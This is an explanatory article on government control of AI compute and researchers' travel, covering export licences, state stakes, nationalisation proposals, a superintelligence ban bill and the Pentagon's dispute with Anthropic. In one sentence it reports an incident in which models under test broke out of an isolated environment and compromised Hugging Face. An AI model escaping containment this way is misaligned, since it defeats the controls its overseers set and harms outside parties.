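# Government control of AI compute and of AI researchers' travel

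## Compute, AI researchers and the forms of government control

Some governments use state power to control the machines that run artificial intelligence (AI) and the travel of people who know how to build it. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips since 2022, has taken a large stake in the chipmaker Intel and, in June 2026, cut foreign nationals off from two AI models. China requires some AI staff at private companies to ask permission before travelling abroad. Some writers and politicians want states to own AI companies outright. Opponents say state control would slow the technology down, concentrate too much power or drive talented people away.

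Most of the argument concerns frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time. Companies that build these models are called frontier labs. The leading American labs are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Their Chinese rivals include DeepSeek and Alibaba.

### What it takes to build a frontier model

Compute is the processing capacity, mostly specialised chips in data centres, on which developers train and run AI models. Training is the long calculation in which a model learns from data, and inference is running the finished model for its users. Researchers usually count compute in H100-equivalents, after a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, explains in *AI Chip Owners* that it divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of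 chips. Google's TPUv7 chip has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit is crude because it leaves out memory and software, which matter a good deal to what a chip can do in practice.

A large data centre is hard to hide and even harder to move. OpenAI's computing fleet had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough power for roughly 1.5 million American homes. A government can find such sites, count the chips, cut off the electricity or post a guard at the gate. Single chips are harder to control because smugglers can carry them across a border in a crate. Access to chips crosses borders even more easily, since a company in one country can rent chips in another over the internet without moving any hardware.

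Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with the weights and enough compute can run the model. The weights are stored as computer files. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A state can seize the file, but the company may have another copy, and once a thief has a copy, the owner cannot effectively recover it. Compute limits what the thief can do with it. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI divided its compute in 2025 about evenly between research and training on one side and inference on the other. Serving a model to a billion people therefore takes about as much compute as developing new ones. Stolen weights would still be very useful to an intelligence agency with a few thousand good chips, but the agency would not have enough compute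 to offer a mass-market product.

AI researchers have tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people pass on by working together and that documents do not capture. Examples include how to tell early that a training run is going wrong and which of twenty plausible experiments to try next. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than the final training of models. Much of what a lab has paid for is therefore knowledge of what worked and what failed, and some of that knowledge is not written down. Governments cannot confiscate this unwritten knowledge; they can only influence where researchers go, whom they work for and what they have access to.

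### Who holds the world's compute

Ownership of AI compute is concentrated and almost wholly private. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) owned over 70% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A later Epoch AI analysis put their share at 71%, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Google alone had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, a quarter of the total. Microsoft had just under 3.5 million, Amazon about 2.5 million, Meta 2.25 million and Oracle a little over 1 million. These figures are estimates from company accounts and analysts' reports, and even the world total is uncertain. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 17.1 million H100-equivalents, while Google's count and share imply about 20 million.

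Governments hold a small share of AI compute. In the dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the share held by governments and universities shrank as companies built larger machines. A government that wants frontier-scale compute today has to buy it, order its owners to provide it, or seize it.

Labs often do not own the chips they use. The figures below are Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025, with the main sources of each lab's chips.

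| Lab | Compute in use (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main source of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Rented from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Its parent, Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Rented from Google and Amazon |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Its parent, Meta |
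| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Mostly its own |

A government could halt most of Anthropic's work by giving an order to Amazon and Google, without contacting Anthropic. Seizing "AI compute" in general would also affect many users other than frontier labs. The five labs together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, which is under a third of the world's stock if that stock was near 20 million. Epoch AI likewise concludes that most AI compute probably goes elsewhere. Some of it ranks posts and advertisements on social media, for example, and some serves the cloud companies' other customers.

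The United States has far more AI compute than any other country. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports, from customs records and production data, that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has ended up there and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share has been growing. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays the same data, puts it at 60 to 63% a year for 2022 to 2024, 72% for 2025 and 78% for the first half of 2026. China received about 18% of the chips by number, but many of them were weak.

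How much compute China can actually use is much less certain, because the estimates count different things:

- Epoch AI puts the holdings of Chinese companies at just over 5% of the world total at the end of 2025, about 1 million H100-equivalents, leaving out smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad.
- A separate study by Epoch AI estimates the smuggled chips at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, with a median of 660,000. At the upper end, most of China's AI compute would be contraband.
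- ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which adds smuggled and rented chips to legal purchases and domestic production, arrives at about 2.8 million and claims no precision beyond an order of magnitude.
- The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, gives 4.6 million in 2026, about 1 million of them in foreign clouds, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian report on China's use of cloud services to get round American sanctions.

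Even the largest of these figures leaves China well behind. Most other countries have very little AI computing power. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, reports that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to hold less computing power than one Amazon site for Anthropic in Indiana. These figures age quickly because the computing power of newly sold chips doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

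### The security rationale

The simplest case for government control rests on AI's military and cyber uses. A model that writes good software can also look for flaws in an enemy's software, and one that summarises documents can also summarise intercepted messages. On this view, a lead in frontier AI makes a state more powerful, and no state would leave that wholly to the market. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy argue that if authoritarian states pull ahead in hosting data centres, they will have new means of repression at home and of military dominance abroad.

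The next worry is theft. A rival that copies a model's weights, hires away the right people or trains its own model on a better one's answers (a technique called distillation) gets the benefit without most of the cost. The worry has some support in a 2026 estimate by the Institute for Progress, reported by ServerNews, that the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by only about six and a half months, although the United States has roughly sixteen times as much compute for training. The institute names distillation as a key reason. American officials have accused Chinese developers of aggressive and malicious distillation, and Beijing rejects the charge. The estimate suggests that owning most of the chips gives a shorter lead than one might expect, but it does not prove theft, since good engineering could also narrow the gap.

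The remaining worry is that a government relying on frontier AI for its defence depends on the decisions of a few companies and on Taiwan, which China claims. According to Stanford HAI, Nvidia supplies over 60% of the world's AI compute, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip.

### Control over compute, from purchase to seizure

Nationalisation is the transfer of a private company or its assets to state ownership, with or without compensation. Soft nationalisation is state control over a company's decisions through contracts, licences, orders or shareholdings, without full ownership. Several steps lie between an ordinary purchase and a seizure, and each leaves the owner less choice than the one before.

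When a government buys compute, it acts as a customer. For example, the US Department of Energy bought El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, for nuclear weapons research, and the supplier could have refused to sell it.

A priority order removes that freedom. The Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 US law, lets the president put government orders first and direct some industrial production. In March 2020 President Trump invoked it to make General Motors accept and prioritise contracts for ventilators. In *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*, Horowitz cites a Washington Post report that Pentagon officials have also discussed using the DPA to press Nvidia's board.

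When a licence is required, a company may not act until an official agrees. Since January 2026 the United States has reviewed sales of Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips to China case by case. The exporter must show that American buyers will not face a shortage and provide the chips for independent testing in the United States. Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026) reports that a share of the proceeds goes to the US government.

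A shareholding gives the state influence inside a company. Washington took roughly 10% of Intel in August 2025. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* takes its count from the Cato Institute, a think tank critical of the practice. The size of a stake does not always reflect the control it gives. At U.S. Steel, for example, the government has a "golden share", which lets it veto some corporate decisions. Stakes in the leading AI companies are still only under discussion. Trump has said he is open to a stake in Nvidia, and Mint mentions reports from July 2026 that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed offering the government 5%.

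The Nvidia case also shows that a government can influence a company without using any of these instruments. Jensen Huang returned as chief executive in November 2026, less than two weeks after losing the post, and the board said it had relied on assurances from senior officials that he posed no national security risk. Mollman (2026), in *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny*, quotes a White House spokesman who called the president "totally involved". Whether this counts as soft nationalisation depends on how much pressure came with the officials' advice, which outsiders cannot see.

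State operation means the government runs the machines itself. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* takes as its model the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation that grew out of a hydroelectric dam begun under President Wilson. Congress rejected Henry Ford's 1921 bid for the site, and the public authority went on to supply the region's electricity. Advocates want a similar public role in computing capacity, power and data infrastructure.

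The most extreme form of control is seizure, in which the state takes assets whether the owner agrees or not. *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) calls for this. A bill in Congress, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026, is narrower. Companies that break its pause on advanced training would forfeit their assets and intellectual property, as a punishment rather than as a way for the state to run them. *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment* (Heffernan, 2026), a hostile commentary, notes that neither chamber had held a hearing or a vote on the bill by early November. As of 4 December 2026, no government was known to have seized a leading AI company's compute outright.

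### Control over people

The mildest control on people is a duty to report travel. Americans with security clearances, for example, must tell the government about private trips abroad. Travel approval is stricter and requires a named person to get official permission before leaving the country. China applies it to leading AI staff at firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). An exit ban forbids a person from leaving at all. Chinese rules on enforcing such bans took effect on 15 September 2026 and cover cases ranging from criminal investigations to possible breaches of the country's industrial and technological security.

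Besides keeping their own experts from leaving, governments can keep foreigners out of the country or away from the technology. One way is to refuse them visas. A proclamation that Trump signed in May 2020, for example, suspended the entry of Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to bodies that support China's policy of merging civilian and military technology.

Limits on access by nationality apply even to people already in the country. Under United States export law, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States is a "deemed export". A foreign person is, broadly, anyone who is not a citizen, a permanent resident, or a protected refugee or asylee. Under such a limit, an engineer in San Francisco can keep her visa and her job but lose access to the model she came to work on.

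## The case for a state-owned AI programme

A government that owned a frontier AI lab would control both compute and people, because it would own the lab's chips and employ its researchers. In the United States, state ownership has supporters who otherwise agree on little. Some fear China and want a crash programme like the one that built the atomic bomb. Others distrust the people who run the AI companies and want the public to take the technology away from them.

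### The security argument

The best-known version of the security argument comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024, he says because he asked outside experts to comment on a safety document, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. He then founded an investment fund for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people at every kind of mental work, and published 165 pages of essays on where AI was heading. He therefore has both a financial and a reputational stake in the subject.

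*IV. The Project*, an essay in Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, argues that the US government will end up running the development of the most advanced AI. He presents this mainly as a forecast. He expects Washington to start asking around 2026 or 2027 whether it needs a Manhattan Project for AGI, and expects some form of government project by 2027 or 2028. But he also thinks the project would be the least bad option, and that an early start would be better than a late one.

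Aschenbrenner argues first that superintelligence, AI much smarter than people, would decide wars. A lead of a few months could be enough, and by the early 2030s the whole American arsenal would probably be obsolete. Superintelligence would then be closer to a nuclear weapon than to a consumer product, and he finds it absurd to leave it to a chief executive or a nonprofit board. He writes that courts, constitutions and generals' habit of refusing illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries, while the labs' special governance structures collapsed at their first test. He presumably means OpenAI, whose board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days.

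He thinks the threat of theft is almost enough on its own to justify a state-owned programme, because no private company could hold out against Chinese intelligence services that had made stealing the weights their top priority. Protection at that level would mean vetting the researchers, monitoring them constantly and having them work in a SCIF, a sealed facility for handling secrets. It would also mean guarding the data centres and giving the researchers less freedom to leave, so a plan to protect compute would restrict people's movements too.

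Aschenbrenner's remaining reason is that rival companies will find it hard to slow down. A country with a comfortable lead could use some of it to solve safety problems, but only if its labs acted together. He doubts that ordinary regulation could keep up with a technology that changed every week, though he also admits he is not confident that a government would be competent.

Aschenbrenner compares the project to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, which makes it less like a state enterprise than its name suggests. The labs, the cloud companies and the government might form a joint venture, with the labs agreeing "more-or-less 'voluntarily'" to merge. Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Once the danger had passed, private companies would develop civilian uses, much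 as Boeing used its work on bombers to build the 707 airliner. This is a soft form of nationalisation, although Aschenbrenner does not rule out literal nationalisation.

The government already vets staff and protects secrets at private defence contractors, and those contractors still have shareholders. The threat of theft therefore supports a close and perhaps very intrusive contract with the labs, but not necessarily a single national project. To justify a national project, Aschenbrenner also needs his argument that no private person should control a weapon like superintelligence. That argument is strong if superintelligence arrives suddenly and in one place, but much weaker if several companies reach similar capabilities at about the same time and sell them as ordinary products.

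A similar proposal reached Congress in November 2024. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on relations with China, made 32 recommendations in its annual report that year. The first, as MeriTalk reported, was to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Commission asked for two powers to support it:

- The executive branch would get broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, along with the money to pay for them. A company is more willing to build a data centre for a government that can commit to several years of payments.
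- The secretary of defense would give the AI supply chain a "DX rating", the higher of two priority ratings under the DPA. A supplier must fill a DX order before any other, so a chipmaker would have to serve the programme first even if a commercial customer had been waiting for months.

Under either power, the companies would still own their chips and models, and the government would become a very large customer with the right to be served first.

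The Commission's case depends on the race with China. According to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, the Commission's report describes the two countries as "neck and neck", with the leader varying by technology. That judgement is about advanced technologies in general and does not establish that China was close to AGI in 2024, or that Beijing had a crash programme to build it.

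### The atomic model

The Manhattan Project began slowly. In 1939, Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt about the possibility of an atomic bomb, and the government responded by forming a committee. The physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for a $6,000 grant. British officials concluded in March 1941 that a bomb was inevitable, but the American committee ignored their report for months, and the full effort started only in December. Aschenbrenner uses this history to explain why he expects Washington to be late and clumsy with AI as well.

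The Army Corps of Engineers took charge of the Manhattan Project in 1942 under General Leslie Groves. The government paid about $2 billion for the project and owned the main sites, while companies and universities did most of the work under contract. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington State, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. Union Carbide and Tennessee Eastman ran uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The University of California managed the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, which J. Robert Oppenheimer directed. Groves could claim the highest wartime priority for materials, which is roughly what the Commission's DX rating would provide for AI. He divided the work so that most of the more than 100,000 workers did not know what they were making.

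There was hardly any atomic industry in 1942, so the state could own the new plants from the day they opened, without taking over an existing industry. Private AI companies already have the machines, the staff and hundreds of millions of customers. A government that wanted a frontier AI project now would have to buy them out, compel them or build a rival from nothing.

The state's monopoly came after the war. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, took over the project's plants at the start of 1947. The Act made the agency the owner of all fissile material in the country, meaning the plutonium and enriched uranium that can sustain a chain reaction. It promised just compensation to anyone who lost material this way. Owners of uranium ore could keep it, but they needed a licence to transfer it once they had mined it. The Act also restricted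 information about weapons and the production of fissile material, regardless of who had discovered it. From 1954, Congress let private companies build and run reactors under licence, and from 1964 it let them own the nuclear fuel.

Chips resemble fissile material in ways that would help a government control them. Both are scarce, countable and made in a few very expensive plants, and a project that cannot get enough of them cannot make much progress.

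The differences between uranium and advanced chips are larger than the similarities. Enriched uranium had almost no private customers in 1946, so the state monopoly did very little harm to ordinary businesses. A state that took ownership of all advanced chips would also take the large share that frontier labs do not use.

A stock of chips also loses its strategic value much faster than a stock of plutonium. Plutonium made in 1945 is still usable in a bomb because its half-life is about 24,000 years. At the present rate of growth, the chips sold three years from now will together have around sixteen times the computing power of those sold today. A government that seized every chip in the country would have a commanding position for a year or two, then need to keep buying new chips to maintain it. It would buy them largely from Taiwan, where American law cannot change who owns the factories.

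AI is harder to monopolise than plutonium, mainly because a thief can copy a model's weights, while nobody can duplicate plutonium. Physics also fixes the amount of plutonium a bomb needs within fairly narrow limits, whereas the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls as researchers find better methods. A monopoly of large clusters would therefore slowly lose control of any particular capability.

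### Forecasts and events

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, is a detailed scenario of the next few years, with invented companies, in which governments pool compute. In mid-2026 China's leaders merge the work of the country's AI companies into a collective led by a firm called DeepCent. They direct more than 80% of new chips to a secure zone beside a nuclear power station, where the researchers will eventually live as well. The United States leaves its leading lab, OpenBrain, in private hands, but officials draw up plans to use the Defense Production Act to take data centres from the labs that are behind and give them to OpenBrain. In one of the story's two endings, the president uses the Act to move most of the rivals' compute to OpenBrain.

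Events up to early December 2026 match the scenario only in part. China has tightened its control over researchers' travel, but there is no public sign that it has pooled its companies' chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites American licensing records showing that by May the United States had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. None had shipped by then. These separate allotments suggest that the companies still compete for chips, although Beijing could pool the hardware after delivery. In the United States, the reported Pentagon talk of using the DPA against Nvidia's board falls far short of handing one lab's data centres to another.

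Aschenbrenner's forecast has also been only partly right so far. He expected frightening demonstrations, such as an AI system hacking on its own, to push Washington towards a national project. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed such an incident, in which models under test broke out of an isolated environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. But no national project followed. President Trump resisted calls for more oversight, and the most drastic response in Congress was a bill to stop advanced AI development. The forecast runs to 2028, so it could still come true.

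### The public-ownership argument

By March 2026 some technology executives were openly discussing nationalisation, while Anthropic and the Pentagon were in a public dispute. Alex Karp runs Palantir, a software company with large military contracts. Futurism reported that he had warned his colleagues that the industry would bring nationalisation on itself if it took away white-collar jobs and also refused to help the military. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he had long thought "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", but that this did not seem very likely on the current path. Neither man was asking for a takeover. The technology journalist Casey Newton thought Altman did not want one, at least for now, and that a deal between OpenAI and the government might ease the pressure on the whole industry.

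People who do want a takeover start from a concern close to Karp's warning about jobs. Spencer Ackerman, a national security journalist, called for one in a column for the news site Zeteo in October 2026 and defended the idea in an essay in November. He calls this a "sovereignty question" because a few very rich men control a technology that their own employees say could kill everyone, and whose expected profits depend on replacing large numbers of workers. He wants the American left to get comfortable with the idea of taking whole industries from their owners.

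Much of Ackerman's evidence comes from inside the companies. Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He was responding to Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic and accused the labs of gambling with people's lives. Ackerman notes that many people suspect such predictions are advertising ahead of the companies' stock-market listings. Outsiders can't see into the labs to tell whether the companies are building something monstrous or committing fraud. Ackerman thinks neither possibility is a reason to leave them in charge.

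Ackerman also attacks a draft bill that Anthropic supports. The bill would let regulators block a model's release if its expected harm exceeded certain levels, which he gives as 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. He describes this as permission to kill up to 50 people. That reading is unfair, because a threshold for blocking a product does not make smaller harms lawful. His broader complaint, that a company is helping to write the rules for its own supervision, is more convincing.

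Many readers took Ackerman's column for a call to bail out the AI companies. One pointed him to France, which paid its industrialists heavily when it nationalised their companies in the 1980s. Ackerman replied that the owners should get nothing, and he names the Defense Production Act as the means of taking the companies. Confiscation would go far beyond the production orders for which the government has mainly used that Act.

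Ackerman's two possibilities call for different remedies, however. If the labs are building something that could kill everyone, there is a serious case for taking it out of private hands. If they are exaggerating to inflate their share prices, prosecutors and securities regulators are better placed to deal with them, and a state that confiscated the companies would own an overvalued industry. He also objects that AI companies are embedding themselves in the security state. Confiscation would give their models to the same federal government that runs the security agencies, so his plan needs a form of public control that those agencies could not absorb.

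In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) argue that if investors lose faith in the two companies, the government should nationalize them and steer their models towards democratic values. They compare this to the government's long support for space and telecommunications technology for the public good. They point out that the founders of both labs said they could be trusted to develop AI for humanity's benefit, then gave in to the market incentives they had warned about. Buying the companies after a crash would also be cheaper, which would make compensation less contentious. The plan's weakness is that it applies only if the companies fail, while fears about private power would be greatest if they succeeded.

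### The superintelligence bill

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas share much of Ackerman's view of the AI companies, but their bill would stop the most advanced work instead of putting the state in charge of it. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538), introduced on 23 September 2026, would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department has rules and a review process in place. After that, developers would need federal approval before deploying an advanced system, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

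The sponsors have described the systems their ban would cover in two ways. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early September summary from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, includes systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The sponsors' announcement on the day they introduced the bill, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers to AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains". The first wording is easier to meet and could arguably cover models already on sale. Both versions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity, whatever its other abilities.

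The bill sets the threshold for the pause at 10^25 computing operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training exceeds the same figure. An H100 chip performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run, so 10,000 of them would reach the threshold in about a month. All of OpenAI's chips together could in principle reach it in around four hours. The pause would therefore stop work on models well short of superintelligence. The threshold would also become a poorer measure of capability each year, since better methods let developers get more capability from the same number of operations.

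Individuals who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company would forfeit its assets and face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as a legal action that cancels a company's charter and forces it to dissolve permanently.

Forfeiture and nationalisation can both leave the government holding a company's chips. A government nationalises a company because it wants what the company has, and it can do so even if the owners have broken no law. It usually pays them, and the work continues under new management. A company would face forfeiture only if it broke the rules of the pause. Its owners would then get no payment, and the work would end. The new department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, whereas a government with a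 Manhattan Project would guard it as its most valuable possession. Ackerman's proposal combines the two policies, since he would take the companies without payment, as in a forfeiture, but without waiting for an offence under the bill.

The elections of November 2026 improved the bill's prospects without making them good. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate, Lau and colleagues report. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. It would then normally need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, including at least four Republicans even if every Democrat supported it. Trump remains president until January 2029 and could veto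 it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes, and the Democrats are well short of both.

Democrats are also divided over how to handle AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker of the House, has not ruled out a special panel on the subject, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdiction. The legislation being worked on in November was milder than a ban. Representative Lori Trahan, for example, was rewriting a bill on frontier AI to require more reporting of safety incidents, as well as audits when AI systems help to build their successors. A new bipartisan caucus wants to limit AI's dangers without giving up American leadership in the field, which is hard to reconcile with an open-ended pause. Democrats can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without Trump's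 signature, and they have promised plenty of both.

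## The case for government power over private AI companies

Supporters of soft nationalisation think a state can get most of what it needs from frontier AI while private investors keep paying for the chips. The United States tried or discussed several forms of it in 2026, and the company it pressed hardest did not give in.

### Soft nationalisation as a policy

In 2024, Convergence Analysis, an AI governance research group, expected the US government to add controls one at a time as its security concerns grew, a process it called "soft nationalization". The group thought Aschenbrenner's recent forecast of a single national project was too simple. Frontier AI had drawn more than $1 trillion of private money and tens of thousands of people, and the labs inside Google and Meta were hard to separate from the rest of those businesses. American officials also tended to credit private competition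 for their country's lead.

The possible controls range from mild to severe. Government staff could work inside the labs, as federal inspectors do at nuclear power stations. Officials could require approval for large training runs, vet researchers or appoint directors. In one of the group's scenarios, China makes a breakthrough in autonomous drones in 2029. In response, the US government leaves the labs in private ownership but makes them put substantial resources into military work, requires security clearances for key researchers, takes seats on the labs' boards and issues permits for advanced chips.

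The argument depends on the difference between ownership and control. A government wants the best models for its own military and spies, and it wants to keep them from its rivals. It cares much less about how an insurer uses the same model to sort claims. Controls aimed at these security concerns cost far less than buying the company, and a later government can drop them if they prove mistaken.

Convergence Analysis offered this as a prediction and recommended none of the controls. Its label is too broad because it covers inspections and safety reports, which are routine in banking and aviation and are not usually considered partial nationalisation. The term is more useful if it refers only to government pressure on decisions that a company would normally make for itself, such as who may use its product and for what. The prediction could also prove too cautious. If officials came to believe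 that superintelligence was close, the legal and financial obstacles to a full takeover might not stop them for long.

President Biden's 2023 order on AI made mild use of the Defense Production Act, relying on its information-gathering powers to make companies report on their training runs and safety tests. Trump later rescinded the order. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that Republicans called even this reporting requirement overreach. In February 2026, a Republican administration threatened to use the same law's much stronger powers of compulsion against Anthropic.

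### What the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the company received a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it won an agreement worth up to $200 million to bring AI into the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. Anthropic's usage policy for the military allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. Both bans existed only in the contract. Anthropic cannot see what the military asks Claude, and it cannot alter or shut down a model it has delivered.

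In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, ordered his department to put similar wording into every contract for AI services.

The government's best argument is that elected officials, not companies, should decide how a democracy fights. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither has any say over a company's terms of service. A supplier's ban on certain uses could also disrupt operations in an emergency. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said its leaders had suggested in December 2025 that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception. No commander would want to wait for an answer while missiles were in the air. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds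 to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, argues that this kind of uncertainty arises whenever a vital supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude was not yet reliable enough to run lethal weapons on its own, given the consequences of a mistake. The company also argued that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen when they wrote existing law, so a promise to act lawfully would protect Americans less than it seemed to. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

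The argument about weapons is more convincing than the one about surveillance, because it rests on an engineering judgement that a model's maker is well placed to give. Anthropic wanted a private contract to limit surveillance as a statute would, but the next supplier could leave the clause out. Rozenshtein, a law professor who later filed a brief on Anthropic's side, thinks Congress should set the rules for military AI. That would also answer much of the government's complaint, since elected lawmakers would then set the limits.

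### The threat and the designation

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created for suppliers through which an enemy might sabotage military systems. Hegseth said he might instead use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first treated Anthropic as a danger to the military and the second treated it as indispensable. It was unclear whether the DPA allowed such an order, but Rozenshtein noted that Hegseth only needed a threat credible enough to change the company's behaviour.

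The threat failed, and on 26 February Amodei said publicly that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give the Pentagon what it wanted. The next afternoon Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, though departments that relied on it had up to six months to do so. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, his order would have covered Amazon and Google, which sell cloud services to the military and supply most of Anthropic's compute. The government could therefore have crippled a frontier lab through a procurement announcement, without taking control of any chips.

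The formal designations, dated 3 March, were narrower and dealt with Anthropic's place in the Pentagon's own supply chain. Officials did not behave afterwards as if they feared sabotage. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract wording and wrote, "we are very close here". In April senior White House officials discussed working together with Amodei on Mythos, a new Anthropic model with advanced cyber abilities. News reports suggested that the National Security Agency had already begun to deploy it.

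*The Cairo Review*'s "Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?" says the confrontation drew public attention to when a government would decide that a frontier lab was too important to leave in private hands, a question that specialists had mostly discussed among themselves.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two procurement laws, as Anthropic (2026) explains in its appeal brief, so the company filed challenges in two courts on 9 March. The courts reached opposite results.

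| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court | Federal court of appeals |
| Law that Hegseth used | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on defence procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Early ruling | 26 March: blocked the designation for the time being | 8 April: left the designation in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the Pentagon, by two votes to one |
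| Does the law require a hostile motive? | Yes | No |
| Did the Pentagon violate Anthropic's right to free speech? | Yes | No |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government's only written justification was a four-page memorandum by Michael. The government had since backed away from its main claim, that Anthropic had a back door into models already in military use, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. Its remaining complaint was that Anthropic had become hostile in the press, and Lin ruled that the Constitution does not let officials punish a company for that. She also found no legal basis for Hegseth's order to contractors. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier, and Lawfare, a website on national security law, had made the same point, writing that "the government doesn't need extraordinary powers to break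 up with a vendor."

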